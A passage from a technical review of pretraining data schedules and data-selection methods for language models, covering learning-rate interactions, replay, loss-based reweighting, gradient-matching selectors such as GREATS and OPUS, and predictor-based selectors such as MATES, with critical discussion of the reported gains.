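| When the mathematics arrived | Its share of the text then | Average rate, relative to peak | Final loss on mathematics |
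|---|---|---|---|
| Last tenth | 100% | 7% | 1.679 |
| Last half | 20% | 27% | 1.611 |
| Throughout | 10% | 51% | 1.620 |

Moving the mathematics from the last tenth to the last half nearly quadruples the average learning rate applied to it, and the loss falls. Spreading it over the whole continuation almost doubles that rate again, but the loss rises slightly, apparently because the extra learning no longer makes up for the weakening caused by the additional training that follows. With a constant learning rate, the average is the same wherever the mathematics is placed, and placing it in the last tenth gave the lowest loss, 1.542.

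Changing the learning rate helped more than changing the data order. With all the mathematics in the last tenth of training, the best schedule kept the rate at its peak for the first 60% of the mathematics and then lowered it. That reduced the loss by 0.163, from 1.679 to 1.516, while the best change of order under the original learning rate schedule reduced it by only 0.068. The researchers compared decay lengths for 19 combinations of model, starting checkpoint and data schedule, and in every one the best decay tried began well after the mathematics arrived.

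The researchers repeated some of the mixture-of-experts runs from earlier checkpoints, at 20 and 30 billion tokens, with the same continuation settings. These runs bear most directly on whether a model's needs change as it learns. At all three starting points (20, 30 and 40 billion tokens), saving the mathematics for the end worked best with a constant learning rate, and spreading it out worked best with a decaying one. The better order therefore changed with the learning-rate schedule but not when the amount of earlier training doubled. However, the range of starting points is narrow, and the runs compared only when to use one source of text, so the ranking of individual documents by value could still have changed.

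### Why web text can help with mathematics

These results also help explain a surprising finding in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026). Developers who specialize a model often mix in some general text, a practice called replay, to stop the model from forgetting what it knew. Kotha and Liang found that replay can also improve the model on the specialized text itself, even though it makes the final training data less like that text.

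Kotha and Liang's main models had 150 million parameters and trained on 4 billion tokens. Only 4 million distinct tokens came from the target domain, which was mathematics, code or written instructions. They measure each gain by the factor by which the original method would have to increase its target data to reach the same loss. When the target data came in a separate fine-tuning stage, replay gave a factor of 1.09 for code, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.87 for instructions. In a single run, with a learning rate that decayed only over the last 10% of training, the factors were 1.53, 1.85 and 2.06.

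The learning rate can account for some of the gain in the single run. The model's 32 passes over the target data took up about 3% of the run. Without replay, they all came after the decay had begun, at an average of 16% of the peak rate. With replay, if web text makes up three quarters of the final stage, that stage lasts four times as long and starts before the decay, which raises the average rate for the target data to about 60% of the peak. Replay also raises the average rate for the mathematics data in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* when the rate decays throughout. It has no such effect when the rate is constant, and in that case replay made the loss worse.

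The benefit of replay in the separate fine-tuning stage is harder to explain this way. That stage had its own cosine schedule, which lengthened with the stage, so replay left the average learning rate for the target data roughly unchanged and still helped. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay may soften a spike in the loss at the start of fine-tuning, or reduce overfitting to a very small dataset. Overfitting was less of a risk in the FineMath runs, which used each page at most once. When the learning rate in those runs began to decay as the mathematics was introduced, replay did not help the 630-million-parameter model at any of three data budgets, but it did help in the shortest mixture-of-experts runs.

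In these experiments too, the learning rate mattered more than the data mixture. For mathematics, decaying the learning rate only during the last 10% of training gave a 28-fold improvement over decaying it throughout.

### Signal and noise

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, turn the idea of signal and noise into a formula. They study a simplified learner, a linear regression trained by gradient descent, in which good and bad data teach exactly the same function and bad data just has noisier answers. Write σ²(τ) for the noise in the data at time τ, b(τ) for the batch size, and η for the learning rate, which stays constant. Time means the number of steps multiplied by η. Up to constant factors, the loss above the best achievable level is

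**excess loss at time t ≈ t^(−s) + η ∫₀ᵗ K(t − τ) σ²(τ) / b(τ) dτ**

**where K(t) = (t + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β))**

The first term is what the learner has yet to learn. It shrinks as training continues, and faster for easier tasks, which have a larger s. The integral adds up the noise from all the steps so far. Larger batches average some of it out, and K is the fraction of old noise that later training has not yet removed. The number β measures how quickly the features of the data decline in importance. If β is 2, noise from 100 time units before the end counts about a thousandth as much as noise from the end.

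With a constant batch size, the good data should therefore come last, where its low noise matters most. But a developer can also reduce late noise with larger batches, which makes good data less useful there. For a run that ends at time T, the benefit of using a good token at time t is proportional to K(T − t) / b(t)², where b(t) is the batch size. The batch size is squared because a larger batch already averages out some of the noise and also divides the benefit of each cleaner step among more good tokens.

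If noise is the main obstacle and the batch size grows as it should for equally good data, the two effects cancel exactly, and it makes no difference when the good data arrives. If the developer can also adjust the batch size to the data, it is best to use smaller batches for the good data, which gives more steps for the same number of tokens. If the main obstacle is the time needed to learn the signal, the good data should come last, and the batches should stay as small as the hardware allows until near the end of the run, then grow.

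Zhu and colleagues derive these results for batch size, so applying them to learning-rate decay relies on an analogy. Like larger batches, decay suppresses noise late in training, and it also slows learning from data that arrives late. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding. Zhu and colleagues also tested a schedule based on the theory on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, which they trained on 108 billion tokens of curated text after ordinary pretraining. The schedule raised average accuracy by 1.70 points over one that holds the learning rate constant and then lowers it. That test compares ways of training on the curated text once it has been introduced, so it provides little evidence about when to introduce it.

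The theory does show that the order of the data can affect the final loss even when the learner's needs don't change. The simplified learner has a single fixed function to learn, and it can learn that function from both kinds of data. The ranking of two documents could also depend on the schedule, because noisy text does more damage at the end of training, when little time remains to correct it.

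### What an experiment must hold fixed

Suppose that researchers insert the same amount of text early or late in a run and measure how much each kind lowers the final loss. These figures are invented:

| | Inserted early | Inserted late |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Forum answers | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Encyclopaedia pages | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Textbooks and forum answers are worth twice as much late in the run as early on. A higher weight for the late steps could explain this, but it would multiply the value of every document by the same factor, so it cannot explain why encyclopaedia pages drop from first place to second. The learning rate schedule could still be responsible for that drop if encyclopaedia pages are noisier than textbooks.

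To rule this out, researchers would have to insert the text at an early and a late checkpoint, then train both models on the same other data for the same number of steps. From the insertion onward, the learning rate schedule, batch size and weight decay would also have to match. Neither model should have seen the inserted text before, since repetition lowers its value. Researchers would also have to treat the optimizer's running averages the same way in both runs, for example by resetting them. Only the checkpoint would then differ, so a change in ranking larger than the variation between repeated runs would reflect what the model had learnt.

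The comparison of checkpoints at 20, 30 and 40 billion tokens comes close to this design, but it ranks data schedules rather than documents. The one-step probes by Yu and colleagues and by Xing and colleagues rank documents, mostly at a constant learning rate, but they don't show how much of a document's effect lasts until the end of training.

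## How can the model being trained score its own data?

The model can score a text by its loss, which training already computes. Comparing the text's gradient with the gradient of the loss on a target set gives a more exact score but takes more computation. Both scores depend on the current parameters, so they change as the model learns.

### Choosing and weighting text by its loss

Dynamic selection at every training step is also called online batch selection. Early versions, from 2015 onwards, favoured examples with a high loss or a large gradient. Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining* that these methods suit tasks such as image classification, where a model trains on each example many times and a selector can reuse earlier losses. A language model usually trains on each pretraining text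 only once, so the selector has no earlier loss for that text to use.

High-loss selection also picks noisy examples. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) reports on fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, which means training the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset. When 20% of the responses in the dataset were corrupted, 43.6% of the highest-loss picks were corrupted. High-loss selection gave an average accuracy of 47.2%, compared with 51.1% without selection. Even on clean data, it lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

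Sow and colleagues keep every text in the batch and change only how much it counts in the update. They first rescale the losses so that the lowest becomes h = −1 and the highest h = 1. Their best rule, LinUpper, then sets a score s and a weight w for each text:

**s = min(h + 1, 1)**

**w = e^(s/r) / (sum of e^(s/r) over the batch)**

Suppose a batch contains four texts with losses of 1, 2, 3 and 5, and r is 1. Their scores are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and their weights are 12%, 20%, 34% and 34%. The rule gives easy text less weight, but it gives the hardest text no more weight than text of medium difficulty, which limits the damage from noise. The number r starts high, which makes the weights nearly equal, and falls during training.

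Sow and colleagues support the rule with a theorem about convex losses, which have no separate valleys in which training can get stuck. If no example weighs more than twice its equal share, they can bound how far the average loss still is from its minimum. The bound is a term that shrinks as training continues, plus the average over all steps of

**δ = sum over the M examples of (1/M − w) × (current loss − lowest possible loss)**

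Giving more weight to examples with a large gap makes δ negative and the bound tighter. Taken literally, the theorem implies that we should double the weight of the half of examples with the largest gaps and ignore the rest, but Sow and colleagues say this performs poorly in practice. The proof also assumes that one set of parameters can give every example its lowest possible loss. The model could then memorize even a serial number, so the theorem doesn't distinguish noise from difficult text.

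The largest tests used random samples of FineWeb. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on about 100 billion tokens, LinUpper raised average accuracy over 19 tasks from 46.56% to 47.55%, although it helped on only 11 of them. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 175 billion tokens, the average rose from 49.79% to 51.14%, with gains on 14 tasks. The rule needs almost no extra computation, because training produces the losses anyway, but it doesn't save any, because the model still processes every text in full. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* argues for reweighting on the grounds that filters and resampling often discard the diversity of the data.

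In a smaller model, with 300 million parameters and seven training sources, LinUpper lowered the loss by 0.06 or 0.07 on books and the two web sources, which all had losses above 4. As a side effect, it raised the loss on GitHub code, the lowest of the seven, from 1.66 to 1.72. Code is easier to predict than prose, so LinUpper gives it less weight regardless of how much the model still has to learn from it.

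*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) describes a rule that does the opposite between sources, weighting each by one over the square root of its loss so that sources with a low loss count for more. In a 30-billion-token test on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, this did about as well as a good fixed weighting. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) gives more weight to text with large gradients early in training and less weight to such text later, when large gradients are more likely to indicate noise. If opposite rules can both help, a text's loss alone is probably a poor measure of its value.

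Reducible loss deals with noise by subtracting the loss of a second, reference model. Gradients directly measure how useful an example is for a target set, and require only the model being trained.

### Matching gradients to a target

*GREATS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tries to find the part of a batch that would lower the target loss most in one training step. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 texts from 32, which is too many to test, so GREATS chooses greedily, adding whichever text seems most useful given those it has already picked.

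Write g(x) for the gradient of the loss on text x, L for the target loss and S for the texts picked so far. Training on S with plain gradient descent would move the parameters from θ to θ′ = θ − η × (sum of the gradients in S). Adding x would then lower the target loss by about

**η ⟨g(x), ∇L(θ′)⟩**

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight slope over a short distance. But ∇L(θ′) changes with every pick, and computing it afresh each time would be slow. A second expansion estimates it from the gradient at the current parameters:

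**∇L(θ′) ≈ ∇L(θ) − η H × (sum of the gradients in S)**

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the target loss, which describes its curvature. Substituting this into the first formula gives the score:

**gain from adding x ≈ η ⟨g(x), ∇L(θ)⟩ − η² ⟨g(x), H × (sum of the gradients in S)⟩**

The first part is the one-step value under plain gradient descent. The second is an interaction term, which lowers the score of a text that would push the parameters in the same direction as the texts already chosen. The overlap correction in In-Run Data Shapley is similar, but it counts all the other texts in the batch.

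H is far too large to compute for a language model, so GREATS replaces it with the identity matrix, which assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. This assumption is exactly right in the two-parameter model but only a rough guess in a real network. Using the identity matrix can also make the penalty very small. If a text and the target have gradients of similar length and the learning rate is 0.001, the penalty for an exact duplicate is about a thousandth of its score. The penalty would be larger for duplicates with unusually large gradients, or if one batch contained many duplicates.

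### Inner products without the gradients

A direct implementation would need a separate, model-sized gradient for each text. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a method they call the ghost inner product.

Consider a linear layer, which multiplies a list of inputs a by a matrix of weights to produce a list of outputs. Training works backwards through the network and computes b, the gradient of the loss with respect to each output. The gradient for the weight between input i and output j is then a_i × b_j. Every entry in the weight gradient is a product of one number from a and one from b, so the inner product of two such gradients simplifies to

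**⟨gradient of text 1, gradient of text 2⟩ = (a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)**

For example, if text 1 has a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1), its four weight gradients are 3, 1, 6 and 2. If text 2 has a = (2, 1) and b = (1, −1), its gradients are 2, −2, 1 and −1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 6 − 2 + 6 − 2 = 8. The shortcut gives (2 + 2) × (3 − 1) = 8 without writing out either gradient. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the shortcut replaces each text's list of 16.8 million numbers with two lists of 4,096.

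Training already computes a and b, so GREATS only has to add the target texts to the batch and run one backward pass. It then adds up the products over all layers to get the full score. On a small GPT-2 model, ordinary training processed 76.2 examples per second, compared with 71.3 for GREATS with the shortcut and 4.2 for GREATS without it.

The example above has one token per text, but a real text has many, and its gradient is the sum of their contributions. The shortcut must then compare every token of one text with every token of the other, so the number of operations grows with the square of the text length. For one target text and a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, forming the gradients directly takes fewer operations once the texts are longer than about 2,000 tokens. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) notes more generally that the faster method depends on the text length and the number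 of target samples. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) reduces memory use by combining the target texts before comparing them with individual training texts.

Wang and colleagues used GREATS to select half of each batch for training and compared it with ordinary training on the whole batch. The comparison is fair because GREATS also runs the whole batch through the model. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B with GREATS raised average accuracy on nine MMLU subjects from 50.4% to 54.2%, but in pretraining, the small GPT-2 model improved only marginally. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the target, which came from the same web corpus as the training text and so left less for a selector to exploit.

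GREATS also handled noise better than high-loss selection in the test with corrupted responses. Only 9.8% of the examples it picked were corrupted, and average accuracy was 52.7%. According to *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, GREATS reached the same accuracy as ordinary training in 12% fewer steps but only 4% less time, because scoring took most of the time saved by running fewer steps.

### Scoring the optimizer's step

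GREATS scores texts as if the model were training with plain gradient descent, so it can rank them in the wrong order when the model is trained with AdamW. Suppose gradients are usually about 10 for one parameter and about 0.1 for another, and the target gradient is 1 for both. Text X has a gradient of 5 for the first parameter and 0 for the second, while text Y has 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The raw inner products with the target gradient are 5 for X and 0.1 for Y, so X scores fifty times as high. But AdamW divides each gradient by its usual size, which makes the inner products 0.5 for X and 1 for Y, so Y would help twice as much.

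Muon, a newer optimizer, causes a similar problem. The update to each weight matrix combines several independent directions, and Muon makes them about equally strong. A direction that is weak in the raw gradient can then account for a large part of the update.

OPUS, the selector from Wang and colleagues that scores a buffer of candidates at each step, replaces each text's gradient with the update the optimizer would make from that gradient. To limit computation, it calculates the optimizer's rescaling once at the start of a step and applies it to every candidate, ignoring how each text would change the rescaling. CoLM, an earlier selector for fine-tuning (2025), also accounts for the optimizer by rescaling gradients with Adam's running averages, according to *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026).

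OPUS takes its target from the pretraining corpus. Benchmark questions differ from ordinary web text, and Wang and colleagues say that using them directly makes the gradients noisy and the rankings unstable. A random sample of the corpus gives a steadier signal but is less relevant to the benchmarks. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues use a text-embedding model to compare every document with the benchmarks' validation questions, and collect the closest matches until they have 30 million tokens. At each step, a small sample from this collection serves as the target.

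The ghost inner product requires gradient entries to be simple products of a and b, which they no longer are after AdamW rescales them. OPUS therefore uses a random sketch, a much shorter list that roughly preserves inner products. It assigns each entry of the gradient to one of 8,192 slots at random, gives it a random plus or minus sign, and adds up the entries in each slot. The text and the target use the same slots and signs, so the signs cancel when an entry is multiplied by its counterpart. When different entries share a slot, their product adds an error that is equally likely to be positive or negative, so these errors average out to zero. For the largest matrix in GPT-2 XL, the sketch is about 1,250 times shorter than the gradient.

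Finally, OPUS draws texts at random instead of taking the highest scores. If U is a text's score after the penalty for redundancy, its chance of being the next pick is

**probability ∝ e^(U/τ)**

A low temperature τ makes the draw close to picking the top scores, and a high one makes it nearly uniform. The draw is random because the target gradient comes from only a few texts, so the top scores partly reflect which texts happened to be in that sample. Wang and colleagues set τ to 0.9. A single text usually lowers the loss by far less than that, so applying the formula to unscaled scores would make the draw almost uniform. The software presumably rescales the scores first.

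### What OPUS achieved

Wang and colleagues trained two models on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb each, GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters and GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion. These are the average accuracies on ten benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model and optimizer | Random | Best static filter | GREATS | OPUS | Random, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, Muon | 39.72 | 40.20 | 39.41 | 40.25 | 40.13 |
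| XL, Muon | 40.29 | 40.74 | 39.23 | 41.75 | 41.29 |
| Large, AdamW | 39.29 | 40.38 | 39.67 | 41.43 | 39.60 |
| XL, AdamW | 40.36 | 40.43 | 39.25 | 41.01 | 41.29 |

OPUS came first in every comparison at 30 billion tokens, and in three out of four it beat random selection even when random selection was given twice as much training. GREATS did worse than random selection in three settings, which fits the argument about raw gradients.

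Some of the gains are hard to tell from chance, though. Wang and colleagues repeated the Large run with Muon using sketches of different sizes. A sketch twice as long should preserve the inner products better, but accuracy fell from 40.25% to 39.34%, which is below random selection. A sketch half as long gave 39.63%. If settings that should hardly matter can move the average by almost a point, this model's gain of 0.53 points is weak evidence that the method helps.

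About four fifths of the larger, 1.46-point gain for GPT-2 XL with Muon comes from one benchmark, WSC. It tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy on WSC rose from 36.54% to 48.08%, but both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Without WSC, the average rises only from 40.71% to 41.05%.

WSC also affects the tests of OPUS's individual parts, which used the same model. Taking the top scores instead of sampling lowered the average from 41.75% to 40.49%, but without WSC the gap is only 0.12 points. Replacing the benchmark-matched target with a standard one lowered the average to 41.03%, but without WSC the standard target did better, at 41.42%. These tests therefore give little support for either sampling or the benchmark-matched target.

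The losses are more consistent. On held-out text from ten subject areas, OPUS had a lower average loss than random selection for both models trained with Muon, by 0.03 and 0.11 on FineWeb and by 0.13 and 0.15 on FineWeb-Edu. For GPT-2 XL, OPUS also had the highest average on six benchmarks that were not used to build the target, at 40.07% compared with 38.09% for random selection and 39.42% for GREATS.

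Wang and colleagues tested whether OPUS could add anything to a static filter by using it on FineWeb-Edu pages with quality scores of 4 or 5, again with Muon. OPUS raised average accuracy from 41.28% to 42.04% for GPT-2 Large and from 41.92% to 42.42% for GPT-2 XL. Picking the highest-loss text from the same pages gave 42.27% for the XL model, so most of the XL model's small gain didn't require gradients.

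OPUS was also run on the pages with a score of 3, while the other selectors used the better pages. It reached 41.72% with GPT-2 Large and 44.99% with GPT-2 XL. The worse pages were only a small handicap, since random selection scored just 0.11 points lower on them than on the better pages with either model. The XL result again includes a large jump on WSC, but without that test OPUS still gains 1.5 points over random selection from the same pages.

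With these pages, GPT-2 XL needed 17 billion tokens to match the validation loss of a model trained on 60 billion tokens drawn at random from only the pages scoring 4 or 5. But if the validation text had the same mix of scores as the pool, about 60% of it scored 3, which would favour OPUS.

Wang and colleagues also continued training Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on scientific text from a pool of 3 billion tokens. The model scored higher on science benchmarks after training on 0.5 billion tokens chosen by OPUS than after training on the whole pool. They describe this as a sixfold gain in data efficiency, although such a ratio means little if the benchmark scores hardly depend on the amount of training. In a later abstract, Wang and colleagues say that OPUS also helps in mid-training and that its scores could serve as a static filter for toxic documents.

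OPUS reportedly adds 4.7% to the computation needed to train GPT-2 XL, while a direct implementation would slow training by a factor of more than 3.5. Scoring takes little computation partly because the model reads only 512 tokens of each candidate, while the training sequences are 6,144 tokens long for GPT-2 XL and 24,576 for GPT-2 Large. The score may therefore miss most of what the model learns from a sequence. Even with such short excerpts, 4.7% seems low, because if OPUS keeps half the candidates, as it did for Qwen, the model reads about 1,000 tokens for scoring for every 6,144 it trains on, or a sixth as many.

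### Why the best next step can be a bad plan

GREATS and OPUS both choose the text that lowers the target loss most at the current training step. They can't save a good text for later, because they compare only the candidates in the current buffer and always keep a fixed share. For example, a selector that keeps half of 32 candidates trains on 16 and discards 16, whether all of them are excellent or all are poor. The learning-rate schedule hardly affects the ranking.

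This matters when good data is scarce. In the FineMath experiments with a constant learning rate, saving the mathematics for the end gave the lowest loss on mathematics. A one-step selector with mathematics as its target would probably have used it as soon as it arrived. Kotha and Liang found that using some scarce data earlier can also help. Besides replaying web text, they tried moving some of the target data into the first stage of training. The best split between early and late use was as effective as using 2.49 times as much target data for mathematics, and 4.80 times as much for instructions, all at the end without replay. These gains were well above those from replay alone. For code, moving data earlier brought no further gain.

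One-step scores can also undervalue prerequisites. Suppose a model has three parameters, u, v and w, all starting at 0, and the target loss is ½(uv − 1)² + ¼(w − 1)², which is 0.75 at the start. There are three texts to choose from:

- a primer with the loss ½(u − 1)², which teaches only u
- an advanced text with the loss ½(uv − 1)²
- a trivia text with the loss ¼(w − 1)², which teaches only w

Training consists of two plain gradient steps with a step size of 1, each on one text. At the start, the primer has a one-step value of zero because changing u does not affect the target loss while v is 0. The advanced text has no gradient. The greedy choice is therefore trivia, which lowers the loss to 0.56. Trivia is again the only useful choice at the second step, and the loss ends at 0.52.

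Choosing the primer first leaves the loss at 0.75 but raises u to 1. The advanced text then raises v to 1, and the loss falls to 0.25, less than half the loss the greedy choice reaches. More steps wouldn't help the greedy selector, because the primer's value stays at zero unless v changes.

This example is extreme because it starts at exactly zero. In the earlier example with prerequisites, u and v both started at 0.1, and the one-step score ranked the basic text above the advanced one. A broad target set also helps, because it is likely to contain some basic material, which gives a primer immediate value. Looking only a few steps ahead may be enough. Two steps are enough in this example, and horizons of 2 to 10 steps were enough in the selection tests by Deng and colleagues.

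*Data Selection via Optimal Control* (Gu et al., 2024) takes a more thorough approach. Optimal control is the mathematics of choosing actions over time when each action affects what later ones can achieve. The method gives each text a weight that stays fixed for the whole run, and searches for the weights that minimize the target loss summed over all the steps.

The solution uses a list of numbers λ_t for each step t, which gives the rate at which the present and future target losses rise as each parameter increases. At the last step T, this is just the gradient of the target loss. For earlier steps, the calculation works backwards:

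**λ_t = ∇L(θ_t) + (I − η H_t) λ_{t+1}**

Here I is the identity matrix and H_t is the curvature of the training loss at step t. The factor I − η H_t accounts for how the next update changes the effect of earlier ones, like the factor of 0.9 in the two-parameter model. The score of a text is then

**score of x = sum over all steps t of ⟨λ_{t+1}, ∇ℓ(x; θ_t)⟩**

A one-step score uses only the current gradient of the target loss in place of λ, so it leaves out everything that happens later.

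This method can give the primer credit for what it makes possible. Suppose the model in the example trains for two steps on an equal mixture of the three texts, and only the final loss counts. The rows for each step show how fast the final loss would fall if a text had more weight at that step:

| | Primer | Advanced text | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step value at the start | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
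| Credit at the first step | 0.243 | 0 | 0.145 |
| Credit at the second step | 0.070 | 0.174 | 0.145 |
| Total score | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The primer goes from having no value to ranking first. But the backward calculation needs the parameters from every step of a run, which is impractical for a large model. Gu and colleagues therefore solve the problem for a small proxy model and train a scorer to predict the results for the rest of the corpus. The resulting scores are static, even though they come from following a model through training. Their quality is also limited by how closely the proxy's training matches the large model's.

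A fixed score also doesn't show when to use a text. In the table, the primer's credit comes mostly from the first step and the advanced text's entirely from the second, but the totals don't separate the two steps. A developer who kept the two texts with the highest totals would choose the primer and the trivia, and drop the advanced text that makes the primer useful. Adjusting the weights gradually and recalculating the scores could avoid this, since the primer's score would fall as the advanced text's weight shrank. But fixed weights still could not place the primer before the advanced text.

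## How can a small predictor keep up with the model?

Fan and Jaggi point out that computing an exact gradient score for a document takes about as much computation as training on it. A developer who scored five documents for every one selected would use several times more computation for scoring than for training. Instead, the developer can measure the value of a small sample of documents with the current model, train a much smaller predictor on the results, and use it to score the rest. The developer repeats the measurements during training and updates the predictor so that it keeps up with the model.

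This works only if documents the predictor represents similarly have similar values. A noisy measurement of one document then does little harm, because the predictor averages over many similar ones. But the predictor can't learn differences in value that depend on details it doesn't represent.

### MATES

MATES trains on random text for 10,000 steps. At that point, and every 10,000 steps afterwards, it carries out the following steps:

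1. It runs the one-step probes described earlier, with LAMBADA as the target, on 80,000 held-out documents in the first round and 20,000 in each later round.
2. It trains a predictor on the probe results. The predictor is BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters that turns text into a list of numbers h. A weighted sum of those numbers gives the predicted value.
3. It scores a pool of text five times as large as the next stage of training needs.
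4. It samples 20% of the pool, favouring high scores, and trains on the sample once.

The sampling method is called Gumbel top-k. For each document, MATES draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes

**score / τ − ln(−ln u)**

and keeps the documents with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing documents one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to e^(score/τ). Yu and colleagues set the temperature τ to 1. If the predicted scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the sampled fifth has an average score of about 0.8, while the top fifth would average 1.4. MATES therefore gives up almost half of the predicted benefit in exchange for more varied text. In a test between steps 40,000 and 50,000, taking strictly the top fifth lowered average accuracy from 45.8% to 45.2%, and raising τ to 2 lowered it to 45.0%.

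These are the average zero-shot accuracies on nine benchmarks, in per cent, after training on 25 billion tokens of C4. (Zero-shot means that the prompt contains no worked examples.)

| Method | 410 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| DSIR | 44.3 | 46.3 |
| DsDm | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| QuRating | 45.2 | 46.9 |
| SemDeDup | 45.2 | 47.1 |
| MATES | 45.8 | 47.5 |

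MATES gained 1.3 points over random selection with the smaller model and 1.1 with the larger one. The standard errors for the nine benchmarks imply a standard error of about 0.64 points for the difference between two models, if their errors are independent, so the gains are about two standard errors. The error from the choice of questions is probably smaller than this, because all the models answer the same questions, but the calculation leaves out variation between training runs.

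SemDeDup only removes documents that are close in meaning to others, without any signal from the model being trained. It still achieved more than half of MATES's gain at both sizes.

Yu and colleagues also report how much computation each part took, here in units of 10¹⁹ operations:

| | 410 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training the language model | 6.35 | 17.67 |
| Probing documents | 0.29 | 0.83 |
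| Training the predictor | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Scoring the pool | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Total | 8.11 | 19.97 |

Selection adds 28% to the computation for the smaller model and 13% for the larger one. The percentage falls because scoring the pool takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the language model. Operation counts may understate the time needed for probing, though. With the larger model, a probe takes about 2.5 seconds on one GPU, so all 160,000 take about 14 hours on eight GPUs. That is around 15% of the four days spent on training, but the probes use less than 5% as many operations as training does.

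Selecting data with the predictor seems to work almost as well as using the probe results directly. In a 200-step test with the 410-million-parameter model, average accuracy was 45.6% with the probe results, 45.4% with the predictor, and 44.8% with DsDm's fixed scores. The test was short, and these differences are within the margin of error.

BERT has already learnt from a large amount of other text, so some of the benefit may come from that knowledge. *BLISS* (2026) describes a method that uses a small model to imitate how the larger one learns, without any outside pretrained models.

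### Documents that cancel or amplify each other

MATES assumes that the values of the documents in a batch add up. In the two-parameter model, a second step on A lowers the loss by only 81% as much as the first, so the values don't add up. *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters when selecting real text. It compared choosing documents by their separate values with choosing them one after another for their value to the group. The two selections diverged after about a hundred documents, fewer than in a single batch. In a 100-step test, choosing for the group nearly doubled the gain over random selection.

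Their method, Group-MATES, predicts the value of a pair of documents. It probes each pair by training on one document and then the other. Write v₁ and v₂ for the predicted values of the two documents on their own, and sim for the similarity of their embeddings, which ranges from −1 to 1. Then

**predicted value of the pair = v₁ + α (1 − sim / β) v₂**

The predictor learns α and β, which both start at 1. With α and β at 1, if two documents have values v₁ = 3 and v₂ = 2 and their similarity is 0, the pair is worth 5. If the similarity is 1, the second document adds nothing and the pair is worth 3, which Yu and colleagues call cancellation. If it is −1, the second document counts double and the pair is worth 7, which they call amplification. For the repeated steps on A, α = 1 and β ≈ 5 would give the right discount.

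In one of Yu and colleagues' examples of amplification, a problem whose solution uses the greatest common divisor is paired with a text that defines it. This pairing resembles the prerequisites discussed earlier, but the formula can represent only some prerequisites. In the example with a primer and an advanced text, neither has any value on its own at the start, so the formula gives the pair a value of zero, even though training on them in order lowers the loss by two thirds. Yu and colleagues also found that their predictor captured cancellation well but had trouble with strong amplification.

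Most random pairs of documents are barely related, so a random sample reveals little about how documents interact. Group-MATES therefore uses a first version of the predictor to find documents with very high or very low predicted values, and pairs each with the documents most and least similar to it. Adding these pairs raised the best rank correlation between predicted and measured values by 0.2.

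Group-MATES selects documents one at a time, taking into account each one's predicted interactions with those already chosen. Comparing every pair in the pool would take too long, so it groups similar documents into 10,000 clusters and selects within each cluster. If the clusters are equal in size, this reduces the number of pairs by a factor of 10,000. Because only similar documents are compared, the selection deals mainly with cancellation.

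Yu and colleagues tested the method on DCLM-Baseline, so any gain comes on top of a strong static filter. The scores below average 22 tests, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100:

| Method | 412 million parameters, 32.8 billion tokens | 1.4 billion parameters, 28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| MATES | 22.3 | 30.3 |
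| Group-MATES | 23.5 | 30.7 |

Without the interaction term, the smaller model scored 22.7, so interactions account for about a third of its gain over random selection. But almost 90% of that difference comes from five tests of symbolic problem-solving, some of which these models can barely do. With the larger model, Group-MATES scored only 0.4 points higher than MATES. Selection took up 12% of all computation for the smaller model and 7% for the larger one.

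The published version of the paper, *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining*, adds a 3-billion-parameter model. This version reports relative score gains of 3.5% to 9.4% over random selection across the three settings.

### Weighting text within a batch

*LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind MATES) keeps all the text and weights it. Its Data Weighting Model reads eight training sequences at a time and gives each a weight ω, which determines how much the sequence counts in the language model's training loss. The weight also depends on the other seven sequences, so the same text can count for more in one group than in another.

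Training the weighting model is a bi-level problem, meaning that one optimization contains another. The inner problem is to train the language model on the weighted text. The outer problem is to find the weighting model whose weights produce the best performance on a target set, again LAMBADA. Solving this exactly would require a complete training run for every candidate weighting model, so the method considers only one step of the inner problem:

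**θ′ = θ − η × (sum of ω_i ∇ℓ_i(θ) over the group)**

If L is the target loss after this step, the chain rule gives

**rate at which L(θ′) falls as ω_i rises = η ⟨∇L(θ′), ∇ℓ_i(θ)⟩**

This is almost the one-step value under plain gradient descent, except that it uses the target gradient at the parameters after the step, which accounts for overlap within the group. The method then adjusts the weighting model to give more weight to sequences where this quantity is high.

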